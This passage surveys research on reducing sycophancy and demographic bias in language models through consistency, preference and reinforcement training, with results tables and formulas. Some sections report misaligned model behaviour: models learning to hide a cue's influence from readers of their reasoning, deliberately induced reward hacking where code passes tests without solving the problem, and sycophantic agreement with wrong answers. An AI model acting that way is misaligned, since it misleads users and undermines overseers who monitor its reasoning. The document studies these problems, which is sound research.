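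The table compares the training methods. "Resists" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not give the wrong answer the user suggested. "MMLU" is accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B, resists | MMLU | Gemma 3 27B, resists | MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resists | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 61.0 | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
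| Outputs (BCT) | 61.7 | 61.6 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Activations (ACT) | 64.0 | 58.6 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| GPT-3.5's clean answers | 61.8 | 52.8 | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 72.0 | 60.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well. Their results support this better for the Gemma models than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Gemini, ACT improved the sycophancy score by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points. BCT improved the sycophancy score by 3.2 points, and MMLU accuracy fell by 1.2. Gemini, which they ran with its step-by-step thinking turned off, had less room to improve because it already resisted most suggestions.

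The fourth row shows why a model should usually train on its own answers. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell by almost 24 points when it trained on answers that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. Those answers also came from prompts without the cue, so the cue didn't cause the drop.

The two methods also seem to change a model differently. During BCT training, Gemma 3 4B's internal states for the two prompts moved further apart, even as its answers became more alike.

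### Preferring the answer closer to the clean one

Direct preference optimization (DPO), in the last row of the table, trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Here the better response came from the clean prompt and the worse one from the cued prompt. DPO worked best of all on the smallest model, but it made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

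Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, apply preference training to medical questions, where the cue is the patient's race, ethnicity or gender. When they varied only the patient's demographics, one existing medical model's probability of recommending advanced imaging differed by more than 15 percentage points on six of ten questions, and by 35 points on the worst.

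A teacher model first answers a question that gives no demographics, and this becomes the reference. The teacher then adds a demographic description, which a program has drawn at random from a list so that the teacher's own biases don't affect the choice. The model in training answers the new question twice. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the answer closer to the reference becomes the preferred one, $y_w$. The other is $y_l$. The loss, from a method called SimPO, is

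$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x')-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x')-\gamma\right).$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ stops the model from favouring an answer just because it is short. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the other.

Poulain and colleagues report a significant reduction in bias, but their method gives the model a weaker signal than BCT does because the model never trains on the reference answer itself. If both of the model's answers recommend too little pain relief for a Black patient, the training can only favour the less biased one. They also point out that somebody has to check the questions first, since a patient's sex should affect the answer to a question about pregnancy.

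Preference training has also reduced the influence of irrelevant social context in an educational prediction task. Across four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, bias fell by 84% and predictive accuracy improved by 52% on average. (When every version of a prompt names some group, there may be no clean answer to prefer, and a developer needs a different method.)

### Leaving the model free to mention the cue

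BCT takes its target response from a prompt without the cue, so the target never mentions the cue. As a side effect, training discourages the model from writing phrases like "the user suggested B, but" in its reasoning. The model could learn to hide the cue's influence instead of resisting it, which matters to anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, train only the final answer to be consistent. Their method, RMCT, samples many responses to each prompt and measures how often the model picks the cued option. Let $p$ be that rate with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it. Let $T$ be 1 if a particular response picks the cued option and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for a response to the cued prompt is

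$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p).$$

Suppose the model picks the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that picks the cued option earns a reward of $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and any other response earns $0.35\times0.4=0.14$. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then lowers the rate with the cue until it reaches 5%, where both rewards are zero. The reward depends only on the answer, not on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

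One study compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The training cue was someone else's argument for a wrong option, and the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On five untrained cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With GPT-OSS, only RMCT lowered the average effect of those cues, because BCT made the model much more likely to stand by a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

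On questions where adding the cue had switched the model to the cued answer, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, whether or not they had been trained on that cue. Control models trained on clean prompts did not show this drop. RMCT caused no significant drop for any untrained cue, although GPT-OSS did mention the trained cue less.

Chance may explain part of the drop in mentions of the cue after BCT. Each response is a random sample, so some answers switch even when the cue had no influence, and a model wouldn't be expected to mention the cue in those cases. If training weakens the cue's influence, chance accounts for more of the remaining switches, and mentions become rarer even if the model isn't concealing anything. But chance can't explain the whole drop. With Llama, RMCT reduced cue following on the untrained cues as much as BCT did, without the same fall in mentions.

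RMCT needed only 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But RMCT used much more computation per question, because it sampled 128 responses to each of a question's two prompts, or 16,384 responses in all. In principle, RMCT can also work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average. It could then be used for bias from the order of options, though Imran and colleagues didn't test this.

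### When the clean answer is already bad

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They deliberately gave 108 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking**, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.
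- **Emergent misalignment**, or general bad behaviour that develops after training on narrow bad advice, for example about money.
- **A shortcut** in restaurant reviews, where a word like "ambiance" predicted the rating in training but not in the test.
- **Sycophancy** about arithmetic. These models had trained on confirming users' correct answers and went on to confirm wrong ones.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the results for ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination. The change is in percentage points, and a negative number means the fault became less common.

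| Fault | Change with ACT | Runs that improved | Change with BCT | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100% | −48.5 | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 | 95% |
| Shortcut | +9.5 | 30% | −13.2 | 70% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10% | +10.0 | 35% |

ACT clearly increased sycophancy. The evidence for BCT is weaker, since 7 improvements in 20 runs could be chance.

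Africa and Mani explain that these models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, so the training reinforced the sycophancy. The sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, which a model with that habit might well use even for a clean prompt, where there is no opinion to agree with. Reward hacking took many forms, which may have made it easier to disrupt.

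Consistency training seems less likely to increase sycophancy in models already trained to follow instructions. In a comparison of Llama versions, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned ones. Irpan and colleagues' better results also came from models that were not usually sycophantic on clean prompts.

Social bias could cause the same problem in a form that is harder to notice. A medical model may assume that a patient is a white man when the question doesn't say. Its answer to the neutral question would then be the one it gives for white men, and training towards that answer would apply it to everybody. Poulain and colleagues' reference answer comes from a teacher model, so it would be biased in this way if the teacher made such an assumption.

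### Right cues and wrong cues

A user's cue, such as "I think the answer is B", is sometimes correct. Most tests of consistency training use only wrong cues, so they don't measure whether the model has also stopped following correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested both kinds of cue in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods: BCT, ACT, RMCT, and AttCT, which matches the model's attention patterns.

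All four methods made the models follow the trained cue less when it was wrong. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the cue's effect, and the other two removed about half. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of it and BCT removed the least.

Training reduced the influence of cues to the right answer about as much as that of cues to a wrong one. The researchers took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and added a cue to either the right answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of the questions. Afterwards they followed both far less, and for every method the two declines differed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

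Some of this is inevitable, because a model that ignores the cue minimizes the loss. The training data didn't counteract this. The cue was right on 239 questions, but on 144 of them it disagreed with the training target, which was Gemma's answer to the prompt without the cue. On those questions, BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion.

Changing BCT's targets didn't solve the problem. One variant used the correct labels to keep correct targets, replace wrong ones if the cue was right, and drop the other questions. On Gemma, right cues still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, and the protection against wrong cues became weaker. This is perhaps not surprising, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell from the words "I think the answer is B" whether the user does. Gupta, Zhang and Jin point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, who use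 reinforcement learning with cues that are right half the time and reward only correct answers. Their models still benefit from right cues, but the method requires labelled questions.

The harm from training a model to ignore a cue completely depends on the cue. If a patient's race is irrelevant to a treatment, the model loses nothing by ignoring it. But a user's opinion about a factual question often carries information, and a model that disregards it may become less accurate in conversation while scoring better on tests of sycophancy.

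The protection also depended on where the cue was. Training always put it before the question. When the cue was at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more than before. RMCT was much less sensitive to position on Llama. The same appeared true on Gemma, but that model had developed a preference for D, which it answered on 54% of questions without a cue. This preference can look like resistance to cues that suggest A, B or C.

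Varying the cue's position during training, as Chua and colleagues had done, extended BCT's protection to cues at the end of the prompt. On Llama, however, it halved the protection against cues at the beginning.

These experiments used small models that answered with a single letter, while BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. The loss of the benefit from correct cues is likely to be more general, because it follows from the methods' training objective.

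### A shared circuit for cues

Training on a user's suggestion also protects a model against a black square or an irrelevant fact, possibly because different cues change the answer through the same attention heads. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for such heads by resetting each head's output to its value on the clean prompt. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads reversed 69 to 92% of the answers that cues had changed, pooled over four types of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

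These heads exist before a model is trained as a chatbot. Fine-tuning a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, made it follow cues in chat format about as often as a fully fine-tuned model. A later stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Deleting sycophantic examples from the fine-tuning data would therefore probably not prevent sycophancy.

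The circuit doesn't adjust for how reliable a cue is. Gemma-2-2B picked the suggested option on 71% of questions even when the user began with "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", compared with 14% without a cue. Cutting the model's attention to an ordinary suggestion to a tenth of its normal level removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions added. Consistency training has much the same effect.

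Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that the circuit was still at work after training with the four methods. Resetting its heads corrected 60 to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. ACT and AttCT had made most of their changes in earlier layers, which seem to pass less of the cue on to the circuit. This may be why protection transfers imperfectly to other kinds of cue, since a change that stops one kind from reaching the circuit may not stop another. For instance, BCT on Llama barely reduced the effect of cues it hadn't trained on.

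A mechanism that remains in place could become active again. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, all the trained models followed cues more often, and the Gemma models lost 19 to 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the original model more sycophantic, and after allowing for that, none of the methods tested on Gemma showed a clear relapse.

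## Reinforcement learning on matched demographic prompts

Consistency training needs a prompt that lacks the cue and that the model already answers well. When no such prompt exists, a developer can compare the model's answers to two prompts that name different groups. Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this with reinforcement learning in October 2026. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a nearly unbiased model more biased.

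### How ordinary training widened the gap

They began with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no chat training, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person. The resulting model treated groups almost equally but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on prompts that name someone's race or gender, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and scoring them with Skywork, an existing reward model. The answers became more helpful by Skywork's scores, but also differed more between groups.

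To find out why, Demir and colleagues had the reward model score the same answer under two prompts that differed only in race or gender. They used only answers with no words for a race or gender, so the text was identical under both prompts. In the table, a positive number means a higher score under the white or male prompt.

| Attribute | Average difference | Answers scoring higher under the white or male prompt | Difference for answers to white or male prompts | Difference for answers to Black or female prompts |
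|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 69.0% | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.236 | 73.8% | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The average preference for white and male prompts does not affect GRPO, because a constant added to every reward for one prompt cancels out. The harm comes from the difference between the last two columns. Apart from the average preference, an answer scores higher under the prompt that produced it, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender (half the difference between the columns). The reward model evidently gives higher rewards to answers tailored to the group in the prompt, so GRPO, which never compares the two prompts, makes such answers more common.

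These figures also suggest that the model was already tailoring its answers slightly before reinforcement learning. If its answers to the two prompts had been alike, the last two columns would have been about the same. The experiment may overstate how much bias ordinary training adds, though, because every training prompt named a race or gender, and most prompts in ordinary training do not.

### Bias in other reward models

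*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models trained on Reddit users' preferences favoured women over men and usually favoured Black people over white people. The researchers put phrases such as "I am a woman." in front of otherwise identical answers. One model, trained on legal advice, chose the answer with that phrase over the same answer without it 98.8% of the time. Adding the phrase to only the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points.

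Reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers mostly preferred answers without a phrase such as "I am white." or "I am black.", and tended to favour the first phrase over the second. The underlying language models had different preferences before training on the Reddit data but similar preferences afterwards, so the preference data probably caused most of the bias.

Kumar and colleagues reduced it with data augmentation, adding copies of each comparison with random phrases in front of the answers. The phrases then had much less effect on accuracy, and overall accuracy barely changed. But this remedy may not help when an answer fits a stereotype without containing any such phrase.

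*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model's training objective to penalise it for matching human preferences better for some groups than for others. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, this lowered the bias score of Gemma-2-2B from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the definition of fairness. The paper also argues mathematically that training with a fairer reward model produces a model at least as fair, apart from a small error. However, its benchmark tests mostly used the reward model to choose between answers, not to train a model.

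Their constraints compare averages across groups, so a reward model that favoured tailored answers equally for women and men could satisfy them. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines fairness as an equal average reward for each group. Skywork's constant preference for white and male prompts would be unfair under that definition, although it doesn't affect GRPO training. The preference for tailored answers, which causes the harm, could still meet the definition.

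### Sorting the prompts

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts from public collections of everyday requests, health questions and facts about public figures. In 1,636 pairs the prompts differ in race (Black or white), and in the other 946 they differ in gender (female or male). One language model wrote the pairs, and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked them and labeled each pair under a policy developed with domain experts.

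| Label | Pairs | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Both answers should have the same substance | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | A correct answer needs the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is reasonable | Advice before a blind date |

The main experiment trained only on invariant pairs. It compared ordinary GRPO with four objectives that link the two prompts in a pair.

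### Four ways to link two prompts

Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the model's answers to them, and $r$ the reward. Response matching penalises the model when its next-word predictions differ between the prompts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}}=\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_y\left[\frac1{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{JS}}(q_t,q'_t)\right].$$

Here $q_t$ and $q'_t$ are the predictions under the two prompts after the same partial answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their mean. HEIMAT minimises the same quantity when there are two groups. This objective also penalises harmless differences, such as "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

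Reward symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and averages the results:

$$r^{\text{pair}}(y)=\tfrac12\big[r(x,y)+r(x',\tau(y))\big].$$

The function $\tau$ is a word-swapping program that rewrites the answer for the other group. It resolves ambiguous pronouns from the neighbouring words and leaves phrases like "Black Friday" unchanged. An answer that scores well for only one group loses credit, but the average doesn't penalise the gap between the two scores itself. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both prompts.

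Reward expectation matching compares the average reward for answers to each prompt, $\mu$ and $\mu'$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{exp}}=\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')^2.$$

The program adds a correction of about $-\alpha(\mu-\mu')(r-\mu)$, with $\alpha=0.1$, to the GRPO reward of each answer to $x$, and a matching correction with the opposite sign for $x'$. It estimates $\mu$ and $\mu'$ from the sampled answers, excluding the answer being corrected where including it would affect that answer's own weight. If the answers to $x$ score higher on average, the correction lowers the rewards of the best answers to $x$ and raises those of the best answers to $x'$. The method therefore narrows the gap partly by reinforcing the best answers for the better-served group less.

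A bigger problem is that rewards under different prompts have no common scale. If the reward model adds a constant to every score under one prompt, $\mu$ and $\mu'$ will differ even when the answers are equally good. Transformed reward expectation matching avoids this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt:

$$\mathcal L^{\tau}_{\text{exp}}=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[r(x',y')]-\mathbb E[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

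Suppose $x$ names a woman, $x'$ names a man, and the reward model adds 2 points to every answer under $x'$. In the first case, the language model's answers are equally good and not tailored to either group. In the second, the language model tailors each answer to the group in its prompt, and the answer earns 1 extra point when scored under that prompt.

| Case | Woman's prompt, her answers | Woman's prompt, his answers swapped | Man's prompt, his answers | Man's prompt, her answers swapped | $\mathcal L_{\text{exp}}$ | $\mathcal L^{\tau}_{\text{exp}}$ |
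|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tailored | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Tailored | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The untransformed loss is 2 in both cases because it reflects the constant but not the tailoring. In the transformed loss, the 2 extra points appear in both scores under the man's prompt, so they cancel.

The resulting correction targets tailored answers. In the second case, take an answer that beats its group's average by 1 point under its own prompt but is only average under the other. It loses 0.1 points, while an answer that beats the average by 1 point under both prompts loses nothing. (PA-GRPO also links different versions of a prompt, but it can check each answer against a known correct one.)

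### What the four objectives achieved

Demir and colleagues used DiscrimEval to measure how much race and gender changed the log-odds of a "yes" in 70 decisions. They also used 698 questions on which the groups should get equal treatment, taken from the benchmark in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025). For open-ended answers, three language models judged whether the advice, the tone and the person's assumed abilities would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer made unrequested comments about race or gender.

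Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest DiscrimEval gap, the lowest accuracy on the equal-treatment questions and the lowest scores on all four open-ended criteria. The four alternatives slowed the growth of bias and reached a similar reward to GRPO on prompts that mention no group. The transformed objective had the best open-ended score. The starting model treated groups almost equally, but the DiscrimEval gap grew during training under every objective.

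Each objective also had characteristic failures in open-ended answers:

- **Response matching** did well on forced choices but much worse on longer answers. When a user asked about the role of a male or female change management executive, the two answers began alike. The woman's answer then described her as a champion of gender inclusion. A few inserted words hardly affect a penalty averaged over a whole answer, but they can change what follows.
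- **Reward symmetrization** let through whole paragraphs of demographic commentary. A woman asking about mortgages learned that women often prefer fixed rates for their stability, while a man got a plain comparison. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts.
- **Reward expectation matching** sometimes changed the advice or framed it around identity or diversity for only one group.
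- **Transformed reward expectation matching** mostly left unnecessary disclaimers, such as "male or female" after the word "chef".

The difference in scores between ordinary GRPO and the transformed objective could be large. In one pair of prompts, the user asked for help finding a Medicare plan for a grandmother, who was white in one prompt and Black in the other. After ordinary GRPO, the model recommended "culturally competent" support only for the Black grandmother, and the pair of answers scored 47 out of 100. With the transformed objective, a pair of answers scored 95.

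BBQ did not detect these problems. Every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, was more accurate than the starting model when the context determined the answer and less biased when it didn't. A developer who relied on BBQ alone would have concluded that ordinary GRPO had reduced bias.

The open-ended scores have weaknesses too. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine the other, so the scores measure the difference between the two answers only indirectly. The judges' agreement was only fair after correcting for chance, partly because most scores were near the maximum. The transformed objective also had a small advantage because the researchers chose its $\alpha$ partly for its high judge score.

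Developers need a model that can handle every kind of prompt. In a second experiment, Demir and colleagues trained on invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts together, applying their objectives only to the invariant pairs. Open-ended answers to dependent pairs stayed about as good as the starting model's, whereas ordinary GRPO made them worse. But the gap on DiscrimEval ended as large as with ordinary GRPO.

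The transformed objective beat ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that call for equal treatment but did worse on those that call for different treatment. Demir and colleagues suggest that their models learned when to treat groups equally and when to treat them differently. The open-ended scores partly support this, but the model could have produced the multiple-choice results simply by choosing "neither group" more often.

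### Scoring each answer on its own

Earlier work used preference training and reinforcement learning to reduce bias without comparing groups. For *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) compiled about 1,100 prompts, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. For example, the unbiased description of a moral person mentions honesty and compassion, while the biased one mentions Christian values and going to church.

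Let $m$ be the increase in the log-probability of the unbiased answer over training, minus the increase for the biased answer. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows. A variant called IPO instead minimises $(m-\frac1{2\beta})^2$, which is lowest when $m$ equals a target of $\frac1{2\beta}$. IPO worked best here, with $\beta=0.01$ and therefore a target of 50.

After this training, the accuracy of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, rose from 50% to 65% on BBQ. Its toxicity score fell from 0.17 to 0.11 on RealToxicityPrompts, a test in which a model continues prompts that may elicit toxic text. The toxicity of completions on BOLD rose from 0.014 to 0.016 for race and from 0.047 to 0.061 for religion, although Allam reports an improvement on every benchmark.

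*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) expanded this dataset to 20,999 prompts and trained Phi-2 with GRPO. Its reward model scores how biased a text is. It was trained on 2,930 sentences that language models had compared in sets of four, choosing the most and least biased in each set. GRPO favours the least biased of the answers sampled for a prompt, even if all of them are biased.

They compared GRPO with DPO (the IPO version) and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that uses a second network to predict rewards. The first two rows of the table show average toxicity, where lower is better, and the other two show accuracy in per cent.

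| Test | Untrained | DPO | PPO | GRPO, 4 answers per prompt | GRPO, 8 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 27.5 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.4 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 41.4 |

GRPO reduced toxicity most, but the BBQ results are less convincing. Guessing among three options would score about 33%, so only the version with eight answers per prompt beat chance. The reward model had also trained on sentences from BBQ. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, all three methods worsened its BBQ score.

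Low toxicity can also come from avoiding the subject. Given a comment about a "jihadist" in the White House, the GRPO model generated a reply about having a friend who used to be in the US Army.

Both methods can discourage openly offensive text, but they can't detect bias that appears only when answers are compared. If a model politely advises a woman to ask for a salary of $80,000, the answer looks unbiased unless the reader knows that the model told an otherwise identical man to ask for $90,000. The paired objectives do compare the two answers, but they would detect the difference only if the reward model scored the answers differently.

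### When groups should be treated differently

The right answer to a question sometimes differs between demographic groups. For example, US law has required men but not women to register for a military draft, and a synagogue may consider religion when hiring an executive director. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when those differences matter. Half of the questions are descriptive and depend on facts or law. The rest are normative and depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts.

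Each of the eight sets has 1,000 questions that call for a distinction between groups and 1,000 that don't. Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first half on which the model picks the right group, and $W$ the number in the second half on which it wrongly picks a group. The scores are

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{1000},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+W}.$$

If a model gets 600 of the first half right and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of the second, it scores 0.60 and 0.75. Demir and colleagues treat their accuracy on equal-treatment questions as equivalent to CtxtAware, but that accuracy would be 0.80 here, not 0.75. A model that always answered "neither group" would reach an accuracy of 1.00 on these questions without ever recognising a relevant difference.

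Models that scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests seldom scored above 0.75 on these. Telling a model to avoid bias lowered its DiffAware score in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it after this instruction.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often contain information about relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They prompted ten models to decide whether the group mattered before answering. This produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

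However, GPT-5.6 Luna was unreliable at deciding whether the group was relevant. The group mattered in half of the questions in each set, but the model decided that it mattered in 97% of the questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. Demir and colleagues used a related model to label their training pairs. That model had a written policy and reasoned at length, so it may have done better, but the trained model would learn any mistakes in the labels.

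Training can also teach a model to recognise differences. *DART* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a teacher's answers to questions about such differences, then added a stage to repair harmful explanations, because these could increase as accuracy improved. After both stages, accuracy had risen from 39.0% to 68.8%.

Training cannot settle who should decide which differences matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values behind their normative questions. They recommend choosing the question sets that suit a particular use instead of averaging all eight, half of which are explicitly about the United States. Wang and colleagues also point out that DiscrimEval assumes people should be equally willing to date someone of any gender or age, so a gap of zero isn't obviously right for every decision in it.

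Demir and colleagues call their labels contestable and plan to release the prompt pairs without their scoring rubrics. Their policy treats positively framed requests as invariant by default, and a dependent label must include the content that should differ. Anyone who wants a different answer for a different group therefore has to justify the difference.

Invariance to race is a sensible default for mortgages, but less clearly so when users bring up their own race. One prompt reads "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?" The model suggested Black-led financial organisations, and the researchers highlighted this as a failure of invariance. The suggestion is an unwarranted assumption if a program added the first sentence, but a person who chose to write it might have wanted that information, so "agnostic" would also have been a reasonable label.

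## Direct comparisons of debiasing methods

Most of the studies above test one new method, each with its own models, training text and benchmarks, so readers can't rank the methods by comparing scores across studies. A fair ranking requires applying several methods to the same model and testing them all in the same way. A few studies have done this, and their rankings disagree.

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang et al., 2020) compared CDA with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Engineers normally use dropout to stop a model from memorising its training data, but Webster and colleagues suspected that it would also disrupt the word associations that lead to gender bias.

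Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, added three methods that leave the language model's weights unchanged:

- SentenceDebias finds the main direction in which a model's representations of swapped sentences differ, and subtracts that direction from every representation.
- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier to detect gender, race or religion in the representations, removes the information that the classifier used, and repeats.
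- Self-Debias puts a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" before a text, notes which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the model's actual output.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) trained small added components, rather than the whole model, on swapped text. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) compared training against prompting and self-revision on three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

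The table gives the main results, and its numbers are comparable only within a row. The last column shows the method that came closest to the ideal without training on edited text. Webster and colleagues' scores are correlations between a model's use of gender and the share of women in each profession. Raj and colleagues' scores are distances from the ideal score, in points, averaged across CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, BBQ, WinoBias and WinoGender, a pronoun test similar to WinoBias. Their "revision" is the version without a worked example.

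| Study and model | Test (ideal score) | Untreated | Trained on edited text | Leading alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues, BERT Large | Coreference (0) | 0.37 | 0.25 | Dropout, 0.10 |
| Webster and colleagues, BERT Large | Sentence similarity (0) | 0.56 | 0.06 | Dropout, 0.43 |
| Meade and colleagues, BERT | StereoSet, gender (50) | 60.3 | 59.6 | INLP, 57.3 |
| Meade and colleagues, BERT | StereoSet, race (50) | 57.0 | 56.7 | Self-Debias, 54.3 |
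| Meade and colleagues, BERT | StereoSet, religion (50) | 59.7 | 58.4 | Self-Debias, 57.3 |
| Meade and colleagues, GPT-2 | StereoSet, gender (50) | 62.7 | 64.0 | SentenceDebias, 56.1 |
| Meade and colleagues, GPT-2 | StereoSet, race (50) | 58.9 | 57.3 | SentenceDebias, 56.4 |
| Meade and colleagues, GPT-2 | StereoSet, religion (50) | 63.3 | 63.6 | SentenceDebias, 59.6 |
| Xie and Lukasiewicz, BERT | StereoSet, gender (50) | 60.3 | 56.0 (adapter) | Self-Debias, 59.3 |
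| Xie and Lukasiewicz, BERT | CrowS-Pairs, gender (50) | 57.3 | 51.7 (adapter) | Self-Debias and SentenceDebias, 52.3 |
| Raj and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of five tests (0) | 15.1 | 14.5 | Revision, 7.7 |
| Raj and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B | Average of five tests (0) | 7.8 | 7.1 | Revision, 1.7 |
| Raj and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Average of five tests (0) | 10.3 | 11.0 | Revision, 4.0 |

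### Rankings by test and type of bias

In BERT, dropout did better than CDA on coreference but far worse on sentence similarity, where the model rates how close in meaning "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". In ALBERT, CDA did better on both tests. Neither method reduced the link between gender and accuracy when the models predicted occupations from biographies.

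The comparison on BERT wasn't quite even. Webster and colleagues pretrained the CDA model from scratch for a million steps, which took 36 hours. The dropout model was the public BERT trained for another 100,000 steps, which took 3.5 hours on the same hardware. They also chose the dropout settings that gave the lowest bias on these tests.

CDA worked best on the words it had swapped. The original version of DisCo, a metric devised by Webster and colleagues, counts how many of a model's completions in each template depend on gender. CDA lowered BERT's count from 1.0 to 0.1 for phrases like "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for first names, which it hadn't swapped. Dropout lowered the count for first names to 0.7.

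Webster and colleagues then ran CDA on names beginning with A to M, replacing each with a random name. The count fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z. They take the drop among the untreated names as a sign that CDA weakens the model's general concept of gender. Some of the effect does seem to transfer, but the reduction was about 70% for the treated names and 20% for the others.

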